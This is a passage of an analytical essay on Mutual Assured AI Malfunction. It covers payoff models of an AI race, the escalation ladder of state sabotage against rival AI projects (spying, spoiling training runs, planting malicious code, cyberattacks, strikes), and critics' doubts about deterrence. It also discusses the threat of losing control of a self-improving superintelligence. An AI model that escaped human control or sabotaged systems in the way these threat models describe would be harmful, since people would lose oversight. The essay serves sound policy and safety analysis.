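After the first change the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The second produces a tie between racing alone and mutual restraint, and only the third makes restraint clearly better when the rival also holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum subtract catastrophic risk only when both states race, so that risk doesn't change the game by itself. In the two-state game above, a lone racer can lose control too, and that alone is enough to make restraint the better choice. Their version doesn't need that assumption, but it depends more on doubts about the prize and hopes for cooperation.

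In their final table, racing is still the better response to a rival that races, by 1 to 0. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race whatever happens, because they think no government is ever in that situation. A state can influence its rival through agreements or deterrence, and by racing it may convince the rival that racing is necessary. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who calls a race inevitable, but it is less helpful to a government with good intelligence that its rival has already started.

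### "Better dead than Red"

The scores so far have made losing control ten times as bad as losing to a rival, but officials may disagree. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, recalls the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", which implied that defeat was worse than risking nuclear war. It warns that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative is to fall behind. If several powers took that gamble, the result would be "global Russian roulette".

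In the two-state game, this means moving the score for defeat from −10 toward −100. The 3.6 percent threshold stays the same, because a state whose rival holds back cannot lose the race. But governments are rarely sure that their rivals will hold back. The next table shows the risk above which a state should hold back, given how confident it is that its rival will too. It assumes that the risk is 1.5 times as high when both states race as when only one does.

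| Chance that the rival holds back | Threshold if defeat scores −10 | Threshold if defeat scores −90 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 80% | 5.2% | 12.7% |
| 50% | 8.2% | 28.4% |

An official who considers defeat almost as bad as catastrophe, and thinks there is one chance in five that the rival will race, would thus accept a risk of up to 12.7 percent. Dread of defeat raises the acceptable risk even more if the rival is certain to race. When a lone racer has a 10 percent chance of losing control, a state that scores defeat at −10 would join the race only if the joint risk were below 19 percent, while a state that scores it at −90 would join at up to 85 percent. If defeat and catastrophe were equally bad, a state would race at any risk short of certainty, because staying out would protect nothing.

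*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) built this attitude into one of the earliest models of an AI race. Several teams compete, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins, so choosing less safety improves a team's chance of winning. The winner's level of safety is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much the teams mind losing. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out enmity above 1, where teams would prefer disaster to a rival's victory.

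If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*) or zero, whichever is higher. Here *e* is enmity, *n* is the number of teams, and μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 1, two teams with maximum enmity have a 50 percent chance of disaster. Halving their enmity reduces the chance to zero. With five teams at maximum enmity, it is 80 percent.

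Information makes the race more dangerous. If each of the two bitter rivals learns its own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. This complicates the case for openness between states. Openness builds the trust that an assurance game needs when it shows that a rival is not racing, but it could encourage recklessness if it shows a state exactly how far behind it is. Armstrong and colleagues assume that somebody always builds the AI, so their model cannot show whether a state should stay out of the race.

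There is reason to rate defeat as less bad than catastrophe. Defeated countries have usually survived, and many have regained their independence and prosperity, whereas nobody recovers from extinction. But superintelligence might allow a victorious dictatorship to rule forever, a fear that Rendall and colleagues consider reasonable even though they oppose racing. An official who expects permanent tyranny may sincerely rate defeat as almost as bad as catastrophe.

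The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when Manhattan Project scientists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote his opinion that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Hendrycks and colleagues say Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and they want governments to stay near that figure with AI. In the two-state game, a government would have to score catastrophe at about −1.3 million to get a threshold that low.

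Few officials are likely to think like Compton, and more evidence about the dangers of AI may do little to restrain one who dreads defeat above all. Evidence about the rival could do more, because in the top row of the table, where each state can be sure that the other is holding back, an official who dreads defeat has the same threshold as one who does not.

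## What does Mutual Assured AI Malfunction propose?

Even an official who fears defeat most may hold back if a rival seems likely to wreck the project before it succeeds. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on that threat. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which they published on March 5, 2025. They revised the paper's longer "expert version" that April. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers.

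Hendrycks and colleagues reject three other strategies. They think leaving AI developers and chip sellers alone would help terrorists and rival states. They consider a voluntary moratorium unenforceable, because armies want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and nobody could verify that the other side had stopped. They expect China to attack an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence before it could succeed. Their plan relies on each state's power to stop the others, so it requires less trust than a moratorium.

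### A threat to rivals with or without control

A state that builds superintelligence can use it against rivals if it keeps control of the system, but endangers every country, including those rivals, if it loses control. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains that either outcome gives rivals a reason to stop the project, so they don't need to know which is more likely. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a Time article by authors of the paper, similarly argues that American security would be in grave danger if Beijing were close to superintelligence, whether or not Beijing could control it.

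How much rivals should fear a controlled superintelligence depends on what it could do. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" might have a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy an enemy's critical infrastructure, but the enemy could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would not have to fear even nuclear retaliation. James Fearon's doubts about AI's effect on nuclear deterrence make a strategic monopoly seem less likely, but they are less reassuring to a country that fears losing its power grid.

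The fear of an uncontrolled system comes mostly from AI that does AI research, which the paper calls an "intelligence recursion". In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks gave the example of a company with about 200 human researchers that might suddenly have 100,000 artificial ones, each working at 100 times human speed. Rivals that wanted to stop the process would have to act early.

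Rivals need to accept only one of the two fears. A government that believes somebody could build superintelligence doesn't also have to believe that it is hard to control. One reader on the forum LessWrong, where Hendrycks (2025) announced the paper in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, called this a big selling point.

### A second reason for restraint

The loss-of-control argument has little effect on officials who trust their own engineers. MAIM can still give them a reason to hold back, because a rival decides whether to attack based on its own beliefs.

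The two-state game shows how strong this reason could be. If its rival holds back, a government that puts the risk of losing control at 1 percent will race, because racing is worth 8.9 on average and mutual restraint is worth 6. But if the rival might sabotage the project before it produces anything, and a ruined project scores 0, racing becomes the worse choice once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds about 33 percent. A government that saw no risk of losing control would still hold back if that chance were above 40 percent.

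However, a government that valued victory at 50 instead of 10, and saw no risk of losing control, would race unless the chance of sabotage were above 88 percent. The word "assured" matters in the theory's name because sabotage must be more certain to deter a government that sees a larger prize.

Sabotage also gives a worried government another option. In the earlier example of a believer and a skeptic, the believer joined the race and expected to score −15. If it could reliably disable the skeptic's project, it would prefer to do so as long as it expected to lose fewer than 15 points in the resulting confrontation. The believer would no longer have to persuade the skeptic that superintelligence is dangerous.

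### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues call attacks on a rival's AI project "maiming". They arrange the possible actions on a ladder, from the least to the most provocative:

1. Espionage, to learn what a rival is building and how far it has got.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly spoil the training of a system so that it performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks that disable data centers or the power plants supplying them.
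4. Physical strikes on data centers or power plants.
5. Broader hostilities, such as attacks on many data centers at once or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

The model for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear enrichment program. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary, and they want states to improve their cyberattacks so that nobody has to resort to missiles. Training often goes wrong for ordinary reasons, so a state could delay a rival's project without leaving much evidence or causing a diplomatic crisis. But a victim that blames bad luck will try again. To deter a project rather than just delay it, rivals must make sure the builder knows they are able and willing to attack.

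Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the builder could protect its project. No data center above ground is safe from hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build, and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. It would also be difficult to cool the data center or add chips later. Rivals could sabotage the construction, and insiders and hackers would still be a threat once the data center was running. The project would be just as hard to keep secret, since people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared.

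If builders learn to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, the lower rungs of the escalation ladder become useless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that deterrence would then rest on threats of missile attack, which they consider dangerously unstable.

### Keeping sabotage from becoming war

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to stay peaceful by itself, so they want rivals to tell each other in advance which projects they would consider destabilizing and how they might respond. Otherwise, a government that discovered a cyberattack on a data center might mistake it for the start of a war.

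They also want states to build large data centers far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos. Hendrycks said in his interview with Frazier and colleagues that an attacker could stop a data center by disabling the power plant beside it. If that plant also supplied a city, hospitals and homes would lose power too, and the victim would have more reason to strike back hard.

States must also be able to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from a data center that runs chatbots. Spies could supply some of the evidence, but Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could also persuade states to accept inspections. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed flights over other countries' territory. An AI inspector might examine a company's code and report only whether it followed the rules, whereas a human inspector could learn its trade secrets,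 though they admit this idea is still speculative. Another possibility is an "off-switch" that several states could use together to stop a project.

Some of their advice runs against security officials' usual instincts. In the announcement, Hendrycks puts protecting AI laboratories from terrorists and disloyal employees ahead of keeping out a superpower's spies. He argued in the interview that trying to keep out a superpower would take many years and drive away the Chinese researchers American laboratories depend on. It would also make the standoff less stable, because Beijing would be more afraid of an American project it could not see.

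The standoff should be temporary. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that economic growth will improve relations enough for countries to develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision and an agreement on sharing the benefits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise expect deterrence to slow AI on both sides, but not to stop it permanently.

### Description and recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" between the AI superpowers. They are more cautious elsewhere in the paper, writing that states are "already approaching" such a relationship and that it "may soon exist". Two weeks after publication, Hendrycks told Frazier that the paper described where the world might be later, and that China was probably not yet paying attention to the idea.

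AI projects were already vulnerable to spies, hackers and missiles in March 2025, but MAIM's deterrent effect was still a prediction. A threat deters a government only if its leaders expect somebody to carry it out, and there was little sign that American leaders did. Less than four months earlier, a congressional commission had proposed the very project that MAIM should have deterred. A LessWrong moderator who admired the paper complained that it presented what its authors wanted as inevitable.

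The proposal is for states to preserve this vulnerability and manage it. The Time article calls on the United States to warn rivals that any destabilizing AI project will provoke retaliation, and to expand its cyberattack capabilities and its surveillance of foreign AI programs. A reader could accept this description of the situation but reject the advice. For example, an American general who learned that China could disable American data centers might want to defend them better, even if doing so was expensive.

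The recommendation is delicate, and its wording has been softened. Hendrycks's LessWrong summary said that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". The April revision says that they "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". The new wording refers to threatening sabotage instead of carrying it out, and it no longer suggests that any competing project is a fair target. Hendrycks and colleagues also deny advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities. But a bluff will not deter rivals who recognize it, so a state that adopted MAIM would have to be ready to attack.

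### MAIM and nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the standoff in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Hendrycks and colleagues expect MAIM to exist alongside MAD. The two have much in common but would work differently in a crisis.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What it deters | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance |
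| When a state carries out the threat | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Main target | The attacker's cities and armed forces | AI projects and their power supply |
| What preserves it | Nuclear forces that survive a first strike | AI projects that remain open to sabotage |
| What would undermine it | A nearly perfect missile defense | A project that rivals cannot find or disable |
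| Intended duration | Indefinite | Until states agree on a safer way forward |

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence most importantly in timing. A country can still retaliate after a nuclear attack, so it can wait until it is sure that one has happened. Under MAIM, a country that waits too long may face a superintelligence it can no longer stop. It must therefore act on a forecast of what the rival's project will become, and it may attack a project that would have failed anyway.

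In this respect MAIM resembles preventive war more than nuclear retaliation, even though "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes it, sometimes uses the word "retaliation". The paper gives two historical examples of the temptation to attack first. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. A powerful state may therefore know that a rival is pursuing a dangerous project and still decide not to attack.

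On the other hand, MAIM's threat would be easier to carry out. Nuclear retaliation would kill millions of people and might be suicidal, whereas a cyberattack on a data center might kill nobody. This makes the threat more believable, but it also makes a government more likely to act on it.

Missile defense is a closer comparison. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings against fortifying data centers, because even a rumor of a protected project could frighten a rival into acting. In the interview, Hendrycks said that he used the acronym largely to allude to MAD and that his main point was shared vulnerability. He gave power grids as another example, since China could damage America's but would expect the same in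 return.

### Does competitiveness fit with arguing against a race?

Besides deterrence, the strategy includes nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other "rogue actors", who may be too reckless to deter. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced AI chips the way they track enriched uranium. They also want companies to protect their models from theft and stop customers from using them to make weapons. The United States and China could cooperate on this, since neither would gain if terrorists acquired an AI system with expert knowledge of viruses.

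Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that the United States make more drones, admit more foreign AI scientists, write laws for AI agents and produce advanced chips at home. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so a Chinese invasion or blockade could cut off the supply.

Hendrycks opposes a race to superintelligence but argues that countries can still compete over robots, chips and drones. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly remained rivals after they stopped seeking a nuclear monopoly. A country can build a chip factory or buy drones without accepting less time for safety.

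The two goals are hardest to reconcile in chip policy, because the same chips can run a hospital's software or train a superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call computing power the dominant factor in AI performance and predict that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". If American chip policy worked very well, it might put China at that disadvantage. The Time article makes this worse by calling for stronger export controls and presenting MAIM as a way to "maintain strategic advantage". A Chinese reader could reasonably see the whole strategy as a plan to keep America ahead and threaten anyone who tried to catch up.

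Competitiveness and deterrence are therefore compatible only if both sides can agree on which AI work is acceptable. Hendrycks and colleagues don't consider AGI a useful boundary, since an AI system may be brilliant at mathematics but unable to fold laundry. They suggest watching for specific abilities, including fully autonomous AI research, which would be a sensible place to draw the line because it could lead quickly to superintelligence. Until AI can do that, Hendrycks assumes that companies will keep developing it as fast as they can. MAIM would restrain states near the end of the race but do little to slow the companies before then.

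### Promotion and first reception

Hendrycks took the idea to Washington soon after publication. He told Frazier in March 2025 that he had spent part of the previous week talking to people "in Eisenhower building and so on", meaning the offices beside the White House where many of the president's staff work. He said that the national security establishment had received the paper well, apart from people who dismissed AI as hype. This is his own assessment of a proposal he was promoting, and officials who respond well in a meeting are not committed to adopting it. He wanted a strategy to be ready when leaders began to take superintelligence seriously.

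Schmidt was well placed to help because he chaired the Special Competitive Studies Project, whose exhibition in Washington drew technology executives and defense officials, as Goldman (2025) reported that June in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy group connected to Hendrycks's center, promoted the paper more directly. In its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, executive director Varun Krovi called the paper "a call to action" and told policymakers to put it into practice.

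The press treated the paper mainly as a warning against a government crash program, as in Nolan's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) and Gizmodo's *Eric Schmidt Suggests Countries Could Engage in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM)*. The warning came in the same month that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the global AI race the "new Manhattan Project", as Semafor noted in *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025).

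Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) at RAND assessed MAIM and its policy implications in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Critics questioned whether MAIM would be stable, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to them that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. A later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, described MAIM as probably the most widely discussed answer to the danger of conflict on the way to superintelligence.

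*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a rival to MAIM that draws on the same Cold War history. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient, so that the industry could withstand a conflict and keep developing. Under MAIM, by contrast, the United States would deliberately leave its most advanced projects within China's reach.

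## Would the threat of sabotage deter a state from racing?

For MAIM to deter a state from racing, the state must expect to be better off holding back. A rival must be able to see what the state's AI project is doing, tell when it has gone too far, and stop it in time. The rival must also be willing to attack a nuclear-armed country.

Critics have challenged MAIM on each of these points. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) checked it against seven conditions for successful deterrence. His critique does not come from an institute opposed to force, since MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 that countries halt the most advanced AI and be willing to bomb data centers that broke the agreement. In the same month as *Refining MAIM*, Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* compared MAIM with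 nuclear deterrence factor by factor. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised similar doubts at RAND. Hendrycks and Khoja answered all of these critics that September, more successfully on some points than on others.

### Seeing what a rival is doing

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a country could see superintelligence coming the way it can see nuclear missiles coming, because developers might hide data centers underground or spread the work across many sites. Even if a project were visible, foreigners might not be able to judge how dangerous its AI was. Abecassis points out that developers themselves can't predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. Developers also keep improving a model after training it, for example by giving it better tools. A foreign government has to follow all this from a distance, largely through spies. AI Frontiers'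 *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to sabotage a project it can't monitor, and it can't monitor the project without inspections. The only alternative he sees is to threaten something else, such as ordinary data centers or targets unrelated to AI, and states have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

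Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already have the job of spying on rivals' technology, and that security at most AI laboratories is very lax. Deterrence could rely at first on what spies can learn, and later on a system of inspections. They add that poor visibility into rivals' projects would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

The point about spies is a fair answer to the charge of circularity if the spies learn enough at the start. Reviewing the debate that December in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney judged that China could probably track the technical work inside American projects, but that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is far harder. The other point doesn't answer the objection. If poor visibility is dangerous in any race, states have a reason to want better visibility, but it doesn't follow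 that threatening sabotage would make mistakes less likely.

### Drawing a red line

A red line is a limit that a state warns others not to cross. In nuclear deterrence the line is an attack, which is unmistakable. But AI improves gradually, so a builder could approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify a response. Abecassis calls this "salami slicing", as do Wildeford and Delaney.

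Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the red line at an intelligence recursion, or fully autonomous AI research. Abecassis objects that this is the last possible moment to react, so it leaves almost no margin for error. Projects would also reach it gradually, as AI took over more of the research. Rendall and colleagues say the early stages are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. If the line were drawn earlier, crossing it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary business, because a model very good at programming is probably also useful for AI research.

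Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, but no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts also manage to enforce laws that require "reasonable" behavior. If talking fails, a rival can use a small act of sabotage to signal to a builder that it has gone too far. Delaney adds that Russia is more careful because it doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down.

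These examples show that deterrence can work without exact limits. But crashing a power grid is obviously hostile, and a pilot who strays over a border can turn around. A company that raises AI's share of its research from 70 to 80 percent is doing what it did last year, only slightly faster, and may not realize that it has provoked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work.

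Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Foreign governments could monitor these more easily, though people would wait longer for some of the benefits of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja are also open to earlier lines, but they expect the inspections that MAIM encourages to make such lines enforceable.

### Stopping a project for long enough

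Sabotage may also be less effective than it sounds. Engineers watch the training of a large model closely, Abecassis writes, so they can go back to the last good version if somebody spoils it. Even Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. Data center operators might stop a similar attack by switching off the power. As for missiles, Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

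Abecassis has some evidence from tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis. In two of them, "Superintelligence Rising" and "AI 2027", the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both projects slowed but continued, and Abecassis had yet to see a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. He calls this a limited sample. The games are also weak evidence about real sabotage, because their results depend on how well the organizers and players think an attack would work.

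Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years. A builder could protect itself, but the time and effort would set it back in the race. Delaney mentions a subtler method, in which China plants malicious code in an American training run, or merely claims to have done so. The American military might then be afraid to use its own AI.

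Both sides of the debate thus expect sabotage to cause delay but disagree over how much. Even a modest delay could matter to a rival that fears American dominance. In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States, so sabotage that cost the Americans six months could have wiped out their lead, even if they later rebuilt everything. Delay does less to prevent loss of control. The builder will probably try again, and its rivals may reach the same dangerous point in the meantime, unless governments use the extra time to make AI safer or reach an agreement.

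### Threatening a nuclear power

Wildeford and Delaney worry most that the threat isn't credible. They note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Washington could make them more hesitant by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects.

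Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of American warning to show that vague threats work. But if fear of a nuclear response keeps Chinese hackers away from the power grid, it could also keep them away from data centers, which would make the threat of sabotage less credible. Their best answer is the escalation ladder, since a state can start with covert sabotage, which is much less risky than an open attack.

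Rehman and his coauthors called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as self-defense and think those words better describe the pursuit of total dominance. Most people today see training an AI system as normal and bombing a data center as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change, and they argue that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Data centers have already become targets in war. Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was already in a conflict with the United States, and the buildings were not on American soil. Bombing a data center in Virginia in peacetime would be a far bigger step.

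In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked when a state would launch a preventive attack, which is an attack made now because the state expects to be weaker later. They considered how power was likely to shift, how well different kinds of attack would work, what losses each would bring, and whether leaders thought conflict was inevitable. They applied this framework to three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms.

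The risk of attack depends heavily on what leaders believe. According to the later version of the study, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, the risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages". Rapid change and a lasting advantage for the first state to build AGI would raise it further. If AI instead spread slowly through economies and armies, a state that was behind could hope to catch up and would have less reason to attack.

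Burdette and Demelash also found that a state was relatively more likely to attack in order to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. MAIM relies mainly on the opposite case, in which the state that is behind sabotages the leader. This may be because a state with AGI knows what it has and may already have better weapons, whereas a state without it has to risk an attack based on a forecast. If so, the country that MAIM is meant to restrain could be the more likely attacker.

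These findings make war seem less likely, but they also weaken the threat of missile strikes as a deterrent, because a builder who believed them would conclude that its rivals probably won't use open force. Rendall and colleagues similarly find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over "ostensibly harmless activity" by a nuclear-armed rival. However, they think either might take the risk if the other's AI were clearly improving itself very fast, as the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis.

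Delaney has estimated how likely each step of this argument is. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he sees a 60 percent chance that its sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The inputs are one researcher's judgments, but they illustrate how a sequence can be unlikely even when each step is more likely than not.

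### Acting in time

A state willing to sabotage a rival could still act too late. Abecassis notes that some people think an intelligence recursion could move too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage.

Mazarr expects progress to be slower and more uneven than either side assumes. Scientists would still have to test an AI system's discoveries, and factories would have to make its designs. Superintelligence would arrive through "a thousand incremental steps", none of which would be worth a war. MAIM therefore fits a moderate pace of progress. As Delaney explains, if progress is too fast, China may be caught by surprise, and if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage.

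Governments might struggle to respond within months. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises about the day after AGI appears. Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the American government's usual procedures. People who fear a rival's lead may therefore be the most willing to skip the checks that could catch a false alarm.

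Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr predicted "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A builder that finished its superintelligence before anyone attacked could prevent the attack. Each side would therefore want to attack early or finish early, and the standoff would have no stable outcome.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to show why nuclear deterrence is more stable. A nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

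(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

π is the probability of destroying the enemy's weapons before the enemy can retaliate, *D* is the damage if it does retaliate, and *I* is a loss that the attacker suffers either way. Suppose *D* is 100 and *I* is 1. If the strike has a 90 percent chance of success, it is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than about 12. If the chance is 10 percent, the prize has to be worth more than 910. Missile submarines are hard to find, so they keep π low, and both sides can safely wait. In a race to AGI, the loser can't retaliate. Either the winner dominates it or the winner loses control and ruins both of them, so waiting is not safe.

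Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics are applying the wrong test, because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. This answers Wildeford and Delaney's worry that a state might be unable to strike back after an AI-enabled attack. But it doesn't make the standoff stable, because the threat stops working once the project succeeds, so rivals must use it early. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that escalation is "unavoidable" among rational states that take no cooperative measures. Any stability would have to come from the inspections, talks and agreed limits that accompany the threat.

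### Making restraint worthwhile

To be deterred, a state also has to gain something by giving in. Rehman and his coauthors argue that it would gain very little, because a state that halts its AI program loses the program, just as it would if a rival wrecked it.

In the two-state game, the threat needed to deter a government depends on how it scores holding back. With mutual restraint worth 6, a government with no fear of losing control would hold back if the chance of successful sabotage was above 40 percent. But if holding back scored 0, the same as a ruined project, that government would race at any chance of sabotage short of certainty, because sabotage would leave it no worse off than holding back. To deter it, a rival would have to threaten more than the project itself. If sabotage came with wider attacks that lowered the score for a ruined project to −5, the government would hold back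 once the chance of sabotage exceeded about 67 percent.

Abecassis describes this as a move from deterrence by denial, which persuades a state that its project will fail, to deterrence by punishment, which threatens additional harm. He thinks MAIM would probably need punishment because sabotage can't guarantee failure and the potential gain is so large. Punishment is also more likely than denial to start a war.

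Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer to Rehman and his coauthors. They would aim the threat at especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, so a state could avoid those and keep the rest of its AI program. Holding back would then be far less bad than losing everything. This works only if the red line is clear enough for the state to tell which methods to avoid. They also argue that MAIM would be useful against a state that raced regardless, because that state would have to spend money and effort protecting its project. That might slow the race, but it would not deter the state.

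The claim that deterrence can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage is less convincing. An engineer whose training runs keep failing for no obvious reason can't tell whether the failures would stop if the company changed its methods. For restraint to seem worthwhile, the builder must know what the attacker wants and believe the attacks will end if it complies.

In the first of the game-theoretic models that Root published in June 2026, the economies of the United States and China would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but they sabotage each other instead. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the possibility of preemptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only once the model includes shared dangers. In the earlier models, much as in the exercises that Abecassis describes, sabotage is part of the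 competition and does not end it.

Mazarr would have the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also disperse, conceal and defend its data centers so that an attack would probably fail. He argues that nuclear peace came from the ability to survive a first strike and retaliate, whereas MAIM keeps both sides ready to strike first. His plan might well reduce the risk of war, especially if AI develops as gradually as he expects. But a government that trusted its own engineers would have no new reason to stop racing.

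### An example: the expanding data center

Suppose satellite pictures show that an American data center has doubled in size. Chinese intelligence knows roughly how many chips are inside, but not whether those chips are running chatbots for customers or an AI system designing its own successor.

Under MAIM, China would first step up its spying and ask Washington privately for an explanation. It would warn that it considers fully automated AI research intolerable and ask to inspect the site. If the Americans refused, Chinese hackers might quietly spoil a training run. An open cyberattack would come next, with missiles as a last resort.

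China would have to decide how sure it needed to be before attacking. The scores from the two-state game, along with some more made-up numbers, can illustrate this. An American victory would take China from 6 to −10, a loss of 16. Suppose that a cyberattack works half the time, and that the resulting tension lowers China's score by 2 points. The attack saves 8 points on average if the AI is improving itself and nothing if it isn't, so it is worthwhile only if China thinks the chance of self-improvement is more than 25 percent. A missile strike might work nine times out of ten but lower China's score by 20 points. It would never be worthwhile, because it would save at most 14.4 points on average.

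If the building held only chatbots, the American government would want to prove it, but the company might refuse to let inspectors near its trade secrets. The government might also worry that an inspection would show Chinese hackers where to strike, and move some of the equipment to protected sites. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a refusal to negotiate, combined with stronger defenses, as confirmation of hostile intent. But according to Clark, the final version of RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* recommends "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers" to discourage attacks.

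China couldn't easily tell whether the Americans were being careful or hiding something. If their refusal raised its estimate of the chance that the building held a self-improving system from 15 to 30 percent, it would launch the cyberattack and perhaps wreck a harmless chatbot service. If the building did hold such a system, the Americans might drag out talks to gain time. An inspection could prevent either mistake if it showed whether AI was doing research on its own and kept the company's secrets safe. The two governments would need to agree on the inspection method before the crisis, because neither would have much reason to trust a method the other proposed during it.

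### Does MAIM need officials to believe in loss of control?

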